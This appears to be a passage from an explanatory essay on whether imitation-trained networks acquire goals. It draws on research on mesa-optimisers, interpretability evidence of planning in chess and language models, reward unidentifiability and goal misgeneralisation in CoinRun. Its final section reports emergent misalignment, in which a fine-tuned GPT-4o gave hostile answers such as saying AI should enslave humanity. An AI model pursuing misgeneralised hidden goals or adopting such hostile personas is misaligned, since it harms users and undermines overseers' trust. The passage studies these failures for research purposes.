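On a fourth view of ends, the maze robot has the dock as an end if something inside the robot represents the dock and steers the robot there. The robot's training and its success in reaching the dock are only clues to whether it contains such a state, so settling the question requires looking inside it. Arghal and colleagues looked inside a language model for a state that represented its goal and could not isolate one.

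In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a bottle cap to explain why behaviour is not enough to show that a system has a goal. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, as its designer did. They therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody or something optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything.

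Hubinger and colleagues set a high standard for having a goal. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by a criterion it represents explicitly. The hand-written maze planner is an optimiser. So is the procedure that trains a neural network, because it searches for weights that give a low loss. That procedure may find a network that itself searches through plans. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", and the phenomenon *learned optimisation*.

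### Why copying a planner might produce a planner

Imitation training could produce a planner, although it only pushes a network towards the recorded moves. The operators who made the maze recordings were heading for the dock, so their turns depended on where it was. A network can match recordings from a single small maze by storing a turn for each view. Across hundreds of mazes, the stored turns take up more and more room, but a general method for finding the dock does not. Because networks have limited capacity and training tends to favour simple solutions, training on many mazes may favour the general method. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a single maze could do so if it is so long that a list of its turns would be more complicated than a path-finding program.

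They express part of this argument in a formula. It measures the work of picking out good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N different situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of those bits. The total for each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

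The fraction is the training that goes into ready-made rules, which must be divided among all the situations. The network can use all of x in whichever situation it is in.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and the ability to do 10 bits of searching per maze uses 400 of them, leaving 600 for rules. With 20 mazes, a network that has only rules supplies 1,000/20 = 50 bits per maze, and the searching network supplies 600/20 + 10 = 40. With 100 mazes, the rules supply 10 bits per maze and the searching network supplies 16. The two are equal at 40 mazes, and the searching network supplies more when there are more mazes than that.

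Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that the situations have nothing in common, but a few rules about corners and dead ends might be enough to solve most mazes. Training also changes weights in small steps, so it may never reach a complete search procedure if a partial one is no better than none. Searching takes time whenever the network runs, so engineers who want quick answers may favour stored rules. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks were probably collections of finely tuned rules of thumb.

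Most of their discussion concerns reinforcement learning, but one passage applies directly to imitation. People often choose by comparing options, so a network that predicts people may have to carry out something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". It could then use the same process to choose its own outputs.

Predicting a goal is different from having it, which seems to leave a gap in this argument. A detective can predict which window a burglar will use without wanting the jewels. But when a network is trained by imitation, its prediction is also its action. If the maze network predicts that an operator would turn left to reach the dock, the robot turns left. A state that represents the operator's destination therefore steers the robot without the network having to adopt that destination as its own. This is enough for the network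 to have a represented end, but not for it to have an end of its own.

### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies this reasoning to text. What someone writes next depends on what they believe and want, but a language model gets only the words. A good way to predict the rest of a document is therefore to infer what sort of person is writing it. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write.

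To illustrate the claim, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the articles by author. The network's own articles were consistent with an A-type author 31 per cent of the time and with a B-type author 33 per cent of the time. Only an O-type author could have written the rest. Halfway through an article, a probe could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, 89 per cent of its output was A-type.

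The encyclopedia contradicts itself, and the network's articles also contradict one another. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, although it can write as a particular author would. The invented authors also had no aims, since they only listed what they believed.

Product reviews come closer to real communication, because reviewers want to praise or criticise. Andreas describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activity showed with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, although the training text included no star ratings. When they held the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews.

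Andreas's evidence about broader goals is weaker. Language models gave truthful answers to a set of misleading questions 38 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The answers changed as though the models' goals had changed, but the researchers altered only the prompt and did not find an internal state that represented the aim of being truthful.

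### Reading a state and changing it

The rival hypothesis is that networks combine a very large number of shallow rules. A chess network might recognise the pattern of a knight attacking two pieces and favour the move that produces it, without working out what would happen next. Many such rules together could look like foresight. To establish that a network has a represented end, researchers have to find an internal state that stands for a future outcome, then show that this state helps bring about the outcome and shapes the earlier steps that make it possible.

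In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turn these requirements into two conditions for language models. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent Austin before it writes "is". But "is" would be a natural continuation whatever the capital was, so the example probably involves no backward planning.

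A probe alone cannot establish either condition, as Hanna and Ameisen showed with children's stories. They gave models the opening sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe predicted the animal fairly well from activity at the last token of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually the original animal did not change. The models may have drawn on earlier parts of the prompt, which the researchers did not change, but the state that the probe read had little influence on the result. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One model introduced a "small, curious fox", for example, and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

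### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network receives one position and assigns a probability to every legal move. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

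The researchers wanted positions that rules of thumb would not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation, and discarded the ones that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded the ones that Leela got wrong, because they would not know which continuation to look for inside Leela. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White delivers checkmate with a rook on the third move, counting both players' moves.

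The experiment relied on Leela keeping separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. For every puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the position, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that the difference would involve something the weaker network missed. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activity for one square, at one layer, with the activity from the altered position.

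They measured the result in the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Replacing the activity on the destination square of the third move, at the tenth layer, lowered these log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. Leela's choice of a first move therefore depended unusually heavily on a square that the player would not move to until the next turn.

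Jenner and colleagues also traced how information about the third move reaches the first. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which copy information from one position to another. One head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The strength of that link is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. In another test, they stopped Leela from using information about what the piece could do after its third move, such as give checkmate. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles used for that test. These effects are hard to explain if Leela recognises good first moves only by their appearance.

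A probe also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Unlike the probe in the animal stories, this one is supported by interventions on the squares it reads.

The results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the square of the first move. The researchers could not describe Leela's whole procedure. They also tested only one line of play, so they did not show that Leela compares several lines, as an optimiser would.

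Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that information about the fifth move often affected Leela's choice of the first, and that a probe could detect a faint trace of the seventh. The attention head that carries information back from the third move seemed to do the same for later moves. Cruz also tested Leela on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disturbing its information about the third move of one line often made it more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it was comparing the two. But the effects varied with the pattern of squares and with whether checkmate was near, and Cruz could not determine whether Leela was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Testing it on positions unlike those in its training data might help to settle this, because a network that works out consequences should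 handle them better than one that recognises familiar arrangements.

Leela is especially relevant to imitation because it learned by copying a planner's output. Jenner and colleagues explain that developers trained this version by supervised learning on the results of an earlier model's searches. The network appears to have acquired some of the planner's foresight. It resembles the exact copy that Butlin considered, except that researchers have examined its internal workings. If only a history of reward can confer ends, Leela's foresight serves no end of its own, but if internal states are what matter, that foresight counts in favour of its having ends.

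However, unlike the maze recordings, Leela's training examples included information about results as well as moves. Leela also estimates whether the player will win, draw or lose, and most of its network is used both for this estimate and for choosing moves. A network trained only on moves might have learned to look ahead less.

### "An accountant"

Predicting natural text often takes a little foresight. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" only because the word after it will probably be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like this to five models in the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, or adjustable values. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. Performance improved with size, and the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per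 cent of cases that required it.

To see why, they used *transcoders*, additional networks that break a model's activity down into *features*, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. At the word "is", Qwen-3 14B had active features for accountants and accounting. Setting features like these to zero made the model less likely to write "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where models had failed to write it, but multiplying random features did not help. The interventions hardly affected sentences that required "a", perhaps because "a" is the models' default.

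The accountant feature promotes the token "an" mostly through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the feature while holding the model's other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker. The model may still be following a simple rule, such as writing "an" whenever a word that starts with a vowel is coming. But that rule would use a representation of a future word to choose an earlier one, which is all that their definition of planning requires.

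Imitation training rewards models for learning this. In the researchers' list of 108 professions, 22 required "an". If the same proportion held in training text, a model that ignored the coming noun could do no better than give "an" a probability of 22/108, or about 0.2, and "a" about 0.8. Its average loss on the article would be about 0.51. A model that anticipated the noun and always gave the correct article a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of about 0.05. The people who wrote the text had the noun in mind when they chose the article, so a model can predict their choice better by anticipating the noun too.

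### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported a longer-range example from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, summarised in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model often ended on "habit" instead and also changed the middle of the line, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the model ended its line on that word even though it did not rhyme.

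This experiment meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the rabbit features led to both the word "rabbit" and the comparison that made room for it. But it involved a few examples from a single model whose weights are not public, and later studies of open models have had more mixed results.

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in Qwen-3. The models usually began the second line without preparing for its ending. Near the end, features that mark the approaching line break became active, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test whether the model had built the new second line towards the new rhyme, they removed the line's last word and let the model finish it with the features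 still changed. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme than when it finished the original second line. In some exceptions, a feature for "night" became active early enough to produce a whole phrase such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, some of them also from the Qwen-3 family. They averaged a model's activity over lines that ended in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. In one example, this changed Gemma2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked each model to complete the second line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance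 would predict.

Maar and colleagues required the second line to beat chance, which it can do by leaning only slightly towards the right sound. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test by asking whether a line written for the new rhyme suited it better than the original line did. The results are compatible if most open models prepare for rhymes, but only weakly.

It also matters where researchers intervene, because changing the activity at the last word of the first line is rather like changing the word itself. A model without a plan, which used that word only when it reached the end of the second line, would still produce the new rhyme. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because the model has processed the first line but not started the second. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied both positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest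 with 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better at the line break than after the second line had begun.

They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme, in 63 per cent of attempts at the most effective layer. This estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its plausible range is 48 to 78 per cent. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In the other models, the intervention had almost no effect, and the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B also uses the line break, so Gemma-3-27B is not the only model that does, but a successful probe is poor evidence that a given model does.

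### Does imitation alone produce it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished assistant, so later training might have contributed to its planning. Base models, which haven't had that training, offer a cleaner test. Maar and colleagues tested base versions of all but one of their models. Their interventions could change most of the base models' rhymes and the words leading up to them, although the effects were generally weaker than in the finished versions. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen report that the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the finished ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but worse at a similar task in which choosing between "is" and "are" required subtraction, perhaps because later training puts more emphasis on mathematics. The appendix compares only what the models wrote, but together with Maar and colleagues' interventions, it is good evidence that next-token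 prediction can produce short-range planning without any reward.

Next-token prediction may still be an inefficient way to produce planning. The recorded text supplies the next word, such as "an", even when a model fails to predict it. The failure adds to the loss on one token but never leaves the model stuck in a sentence that it can't finish properly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models face more pressure to plan when reinforcement learning makes them continue from their own mistakes. Butlin and Sutton could welcome this point because it gives reward a part in strengthening planning, but the results from base models suggest that planning can begin without reward.

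### From a planned word to a lasting end

A plan to write "rabbit" is a modest end. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a model still pursues the word after writing it. A traveller who wants to reach the station still wants to when the first road is closed. Hanna and Ameisen put a similar obstacle in the models' way by supplying the wrong article, then checked whether they still wrote the expected noun. Even the best models did so only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The test did not count answers that reached the noun by adding a word, such as "a trained accountant", so it may underestimate the models' persistence. On the "is" and "are" task, however, the larger models tended to change the answer to fit the verb. If several dogs were left but the researchers had written "is", the models would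 often say that there was one.

Andreas suggests a way of telling beliefs from desires inside a network. A belief carries a lot of information about what the system has observed. A desire does not depend on those observations, but carries a lot of information about what the system will do. The state for "rabbit" depends on the line the model has just read, so by this standard it is partly a belief. It resembles an expectation about how the couplet will end, which the model makes true by writing the ending. A more lasting end would stay the same as the text changed, but lead to different words in different situations.

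Leela does better on this test, because it favours winning moves in position after position. But the state that Jenner and colleagues found represents a later move, which is at most an instrumental end. The final end would be winning, and neither they nor Cruz looked for a state that represents it. Leela's estimate of the result is a natural candidate, but someone would have to show that the network uses it to choose between lines of play. Otherwise its moves might come from a process that always leads towards a win without representing winning as something to aim for.

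The planning a transformer can do before each output is also limited, because it has a fixed number of layers. Andreas saw this as a reason to doubt that the language models of 2022 could plan as conventional search programs do. Models that write out their reasoning can store intermediate steps in the text, which partly removes the limit. They can also write down a goal and return to it, but that goal can be lost when the conversation ends.

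Stronger evidence would be a state that works like the coordinates in the hand-written maze planner. Changing them redirects the planner from any starting point, by whatever route is open. The unit in the review network has some of this generality, because holding it at one value changed the tone of whatever the network wrote. But it represents a tone rather than an outcome, and Radford and colleagues had to hold it in place. In a comparable experiment on the maze robot, researchers would look for a state that represents the dock, alter it to represent another corner, and block the usual corridors. If the robot reached the new corner from many starting points, it would have a represented end in much the same sense as the planner, even though its training examples contained only pictures and turns.

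## Do examples determine which end is learned?

If researchers found a state in the maze network that steered the robot to the dock, they would still have to determine what that state represented. In every recording, the dock was in the same corner of the maze, the green lamp was there, and the operators stopped there. A network aiming for the lamp, the corner or the stopping place would have made the same turns. Mathematicians have worked out how far such recordings can determine which end a system is pursuing, and experiments show which ends trained systems acquire when the examples fit several.

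### Three rewards for one route

The mathematical work treats an end as a reward function, which assigns a number to every move. Suppose a robot drives left or right along a corridor of three cells, and a run ends when it reaches the dock in cell 3. If it goes left in cell 1, it hits the wall and stays put. The operators always drove it right. Each of the three reward functions below makes that behaviour optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more.

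| Move | Dock reward | Middle-cell reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 into the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Cell 2 back to cell 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Cell 2 to the dock | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor γ is 0.9, as before. Under the dock reward, a robot in cell 1 that keeps going right earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it bumps into the wall first, the reward comes one step later, so it earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In cell 2, going right earns 10, and turning back first earns 8.1. Going right is therefore better by 0.9 in cell 1 and by 1.9 in cell 2.

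The middle-cell reward gives nothing for reaching the dock, but going right is still the better move in both cells. In cell 1, going right earns 9, against 8.1 for bumping into the wall first. In cell 2, going right earns 0 and turning back earns −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. The margins are again 0.9 and 1.9. Someone who read the reward without doing these sums might conclude that the robot wants to be in cell 2.

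A formula turns the dock reward into the middle-cell reward. It gives each cell s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Here Φ is 10 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. Whatever the formula adds when the robot enters a cell, it takes away when the robot leaves, so all routes from the same starting cell gain or lose the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that additions of this form never change which policy is best. They wanted to speed up reinforcement learning by adding rewards that act as hints. Unless the engineer knows more about the environment, rescaling the reward is the only other change guaranteed to keep the same policy best.

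A reward that is always zero makes all policies equally good, so always going right is optimal under it too. In a task that never ends, any constant reward has the same effect.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward and found that flawless demonstrations are among the least informative. Suppose instead that the operators made mistakes, but made worse ones less often, with the chance of each move proportional to the exponential of how good it is. With the margins above, they would go right 71 per cent of the time in cell 1 and 87 per cent of the time in cell 2. These rates rule out the zero reward, under which they would go right half the time in both cells. But the middle-cell reward would also produce rates of 71 and 87 per cent,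 so no number of such recordings could distinguish it from the dock reward.

This ambiguity does no harm while the corridor stays the same, because the same moves are best under every candidate reward. Now suppose a builder opens a door from cell 1 straight to the dock. Under the dock reward, the door earns 10 and the old route 9, so the robot should use the door. But the recordings contain no trip through it. A reward that matches the middle-cell reward on the old moves could give the new move any value, and if that value is 0, the robot should ignore the door. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when two environments allow very different situations, the reward a system learns in one depends mostly on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. They prove that smaller changes in where moves lead can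 cause similar problems.

These theorems limit what any person or learning method could work out about the operators' end from the recordings alone. They don't describe what happens inside the maze network, because imitation training doesn't involve fitting a reward function.

### Pursuing one end badly or another end well

The corridor calculations assume that the demonstrator mostly chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward into a policy and includes all the agent's mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that any reward can explain any policy when paired with a suitable planner, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

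A robot that always goes right might therefore want to reach the dock and be good at getting there. It might want nothing and have a planner that goes right regardless. It might also want to avoid the dock but always choose the worst available move for doing so.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which end the robot has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn "wants the dock and chooses well" into "wants to avoid the dock and chooses badly" by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back, so the two programs are almost equally long. The explanation on which the robot wants nothing is close to the shortest possible, since it needs little more than the policy itself.

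A realistic account of a person would be much longer. In one experiment, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to state the size of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Watching the person in more situations doesn't remove the problem, because a suitable planner can explain any behaviour there too.

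People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which ends are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. They treat their result as a case of the is–ought gap. Dennett's intentional stance explicitly includes such an assumption, since anyone who adopts it predicts that a system will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. An interpretationist can therefore reject the interpretation that the robot is trying to avoid the dock and always failing, but only by using a standard of rationality that doesn't come from the robot's behaviour.

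The theorem also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. An engineer who opens the hand-written maze planner finds numbers that decrease towards the dock and a rule for moving to lower numbers. This is good evidence that the planner isn't trying to stay away from the dock and failing.

### What further experiments can recover

An observer who can rebuild the maze can rule out more of the agent's possible rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the set of all rewards that fit a given policy, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how further mazes shrink it. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may be that only x matters to the agent, or that another square y matters a little too and the agent passes through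 y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Moving the walls distinguishes these possibilities. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4 steps away.

An experimenter who could decide freely where every move leads would need few experiments to learn how much an agent values each square. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of squares, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best square. A similar series finds the worst. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads either to the best square or to the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent switches, the experimenter learns how much the square is worth to the agent. The experimenter can test all these squares at once. With 64 squares, six rounds find the best, six find the worst, and seven more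 give every remaining value to within a hundredth of the difference between the best and worst values.

Even this method can't detect a constant reward, since an agent that finds everything equally good may behave in any way. It also can't reveal the units of the reward, but Amin and Singh don't regard a difference in units as a real difference. They attach rewards to squares rather than moves, which excludes the middle-cell reward from the start. Observers learn less when they have less freedom to experiment. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a 10 by 10 grid whose best square was worth 10, and even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's value by more than 5.

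The result also assumes that the agent always acts optimally, sees everything relevant and carries its end perfectly into new environments. Arghal and colleagues point out that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. Their own model sometimes fetched a useless key, and an experimenter who assumed these detours were optimal would conclude that the key was valuable.

Even an observer who knows a system's end may be unable to predict what it will do, because that also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients as possible healthy. It has learned exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. A succeeds in 60 per cent and B in 40 per cent. Doctors now want to use the system for people who also take a drug that holds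 their blood pressure at one level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit everything the system has seen. In one model, if blood pressure is held fixed, A would succeed in 80 per cent of patients and B in 20 per cent. In the other, A would succeed in 40 per cent and B in 80 per cent. Nobody can tell from the system's past choices which model it has learned. An observer can prove only that the system predicts a success rate for A between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than for B.

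Observing the system in further environments narrows such ranges. But if the system learns that something about the patients has changed, but not what, an observer can't rule out any choice. A hidden end widens the range. Suppose the system cares about its own measure of health, which shows a healthy patient at least 90 per cent of the time when the official measure does. It might then expect A to do anywhere from 64 points worse to 82 points better. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, an observer can't use past behaviour to predict the choice. These ranges depend on the assumptions that the system knows the effects of its actions in training and that it chooses the action it thinks best. Bellot and colleagues show that both assumptions can be loosened, though the predictions become weaker. They think the first may be reasonable for systems trained on reward, but a network that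 only copied recorded moves might not come close to satisfying either.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Recordings can also leave open whether a system has any relevant end. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the network that can't see the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is already on. Drivers hold the pedal down for many frames in a row, so the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the network that sees it learns to treat it as a cause of braking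 when it is an effect.

To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues took five standard simulated tasks and added information about the previous action. In three Atari games, for example, they showed it as a small symbol on the screen. The networks that received this information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them, even though it should, if anything, have made the tasks easier. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better in recordings kept out of training but scored fewer points when they played.

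They found the same pattern in an earlier driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one without them, but it drove only a little over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Engineers usually check a trained network on held-out recordings, and in these cases the network that drove worse scored better on that check.

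More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the brake light also comes on with braking in those. De Haan and colleagues corrected the error only by using information from outside the recordings. They either let candidate policies act and scored the results, or asked the expert what to do in chosen situations. A car that brakes only when its brake light is on isn't trying to avoid pedestrians, although someone who watched it reproduce the recorded drives would think it was.

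### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that reward doesn't always remove the ambiguity, even though it depends on the result that the designers care about. They trained a network by reinforcement learning, with no imitation, to play CoinRun. In this game, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

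When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the character still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call such failures *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them for something other than what earned the reward.

Counting coins can hide the failure, because an agent that runs right often touches the coin by accident. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

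The agent might instead have been trying to move right or to reach a tall wall that faces left, and it is hard to tell which. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured moving right. They also found that the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute goal from the part that chooses moves, so the network as a whole may have no single aim.

Three of the four views of ends give different accounts of this agent. An interpretationist would attribute whichever end best predicts its moves, which isn't getting the coin. Butlin's account depends on what training promoted, which was touching coins, so an agent that runs past one seems to be failing at its own goal. On the view that ends are internal states, getting the coin is probably not one of this agent's ends. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen,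 2024) studied agents trained on the same game, and its results suggest that their internal states don't represent the coin.

A little variety in training can make a large difference to which end an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learned to find coins elsewhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

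Instrumental ends can outlast their usefulness in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which required a key. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys could not earn it any reward.

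### Imitators that learn to experiment

So far, the examples have supplied less than their designers hoped, but sometimes a network learns from recorded actions how to act correctly in ways the recordings never showed. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a system could learn to do science just by reading about other people's experiments.

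In Lampinen and colleagues' first task, five variables, A to E, influence one another in a pattern that changes each episode. The player can set one variable at a time and see what happens to the rest. After five such experiments, the player is told which variable to make as high as possible. A programmed expert set each variable once, worked out the pattern, and then took the best action. The researchers trained a network to copy the expert's actions, without giving it any reward.

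The training examples left out one kind of influence. D never affected E, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated because something else affected both. In the test, D strongly affected E, and in the hardest version, setting D was the best way to raise E. The expert in the recordings had never set D to raise E, because it would not have worked.

The network earned close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether it was using a shortcut, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the target its highest value or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with the target. The network's choices matched the best action significantly more often than they matched any of four such rules. In a larger version with ten variables, the network received a list of the five that mattered. It learned to experiment on exactly those five,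 even when that combination had never appeared in training.

Unlike the drivers' recordings, these examples contained experiments. Because the expert varied one thing at a time, the network could learn to tell causes from correlations and could run its own experiments at test time. In the psychologists' terms, this is closer to emulation than to imitation, since the network reached the result by an action it had not seen anyone use for that purpose. However, the network was given the name of the variable to aim at. The study therefore shows that imitation can teach a network to pursue a stated end by new means, but it doesn't show that the network would settle on an end without being told.

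The study has other limits. It used only a few variables with simple relations, and training used an unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn from their own actions to generally develop more robust strategies.

### The same code for a different reason

Examples can also change behaviour far outside the task they show. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but does not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. In some of them, it said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions.

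The most informative control kept the insecure code but had the user explain that it was for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on secure code. The assistant's responses were the same in both insecure sets, so the code alone can't explain the hostility.

Andreas's idea that a model predicts text partly by representing its writer suggests why the request matters. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but a teacher who writes the same flaws on request is not. If fine-tuning makes a malicious writer more likely in general, the change will show up in answers about politics as well as in code. The formula for the loss allows the two data sets to have different effects, because π(a|s) depends on the situation and they pair the same outputs with different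 situations.

Later work reproduced the effect with other data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal features that correspond to unpleasant characters. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behaviour most strongly. This is better evidence for the explanation in terms of characters than the models' answers alone.

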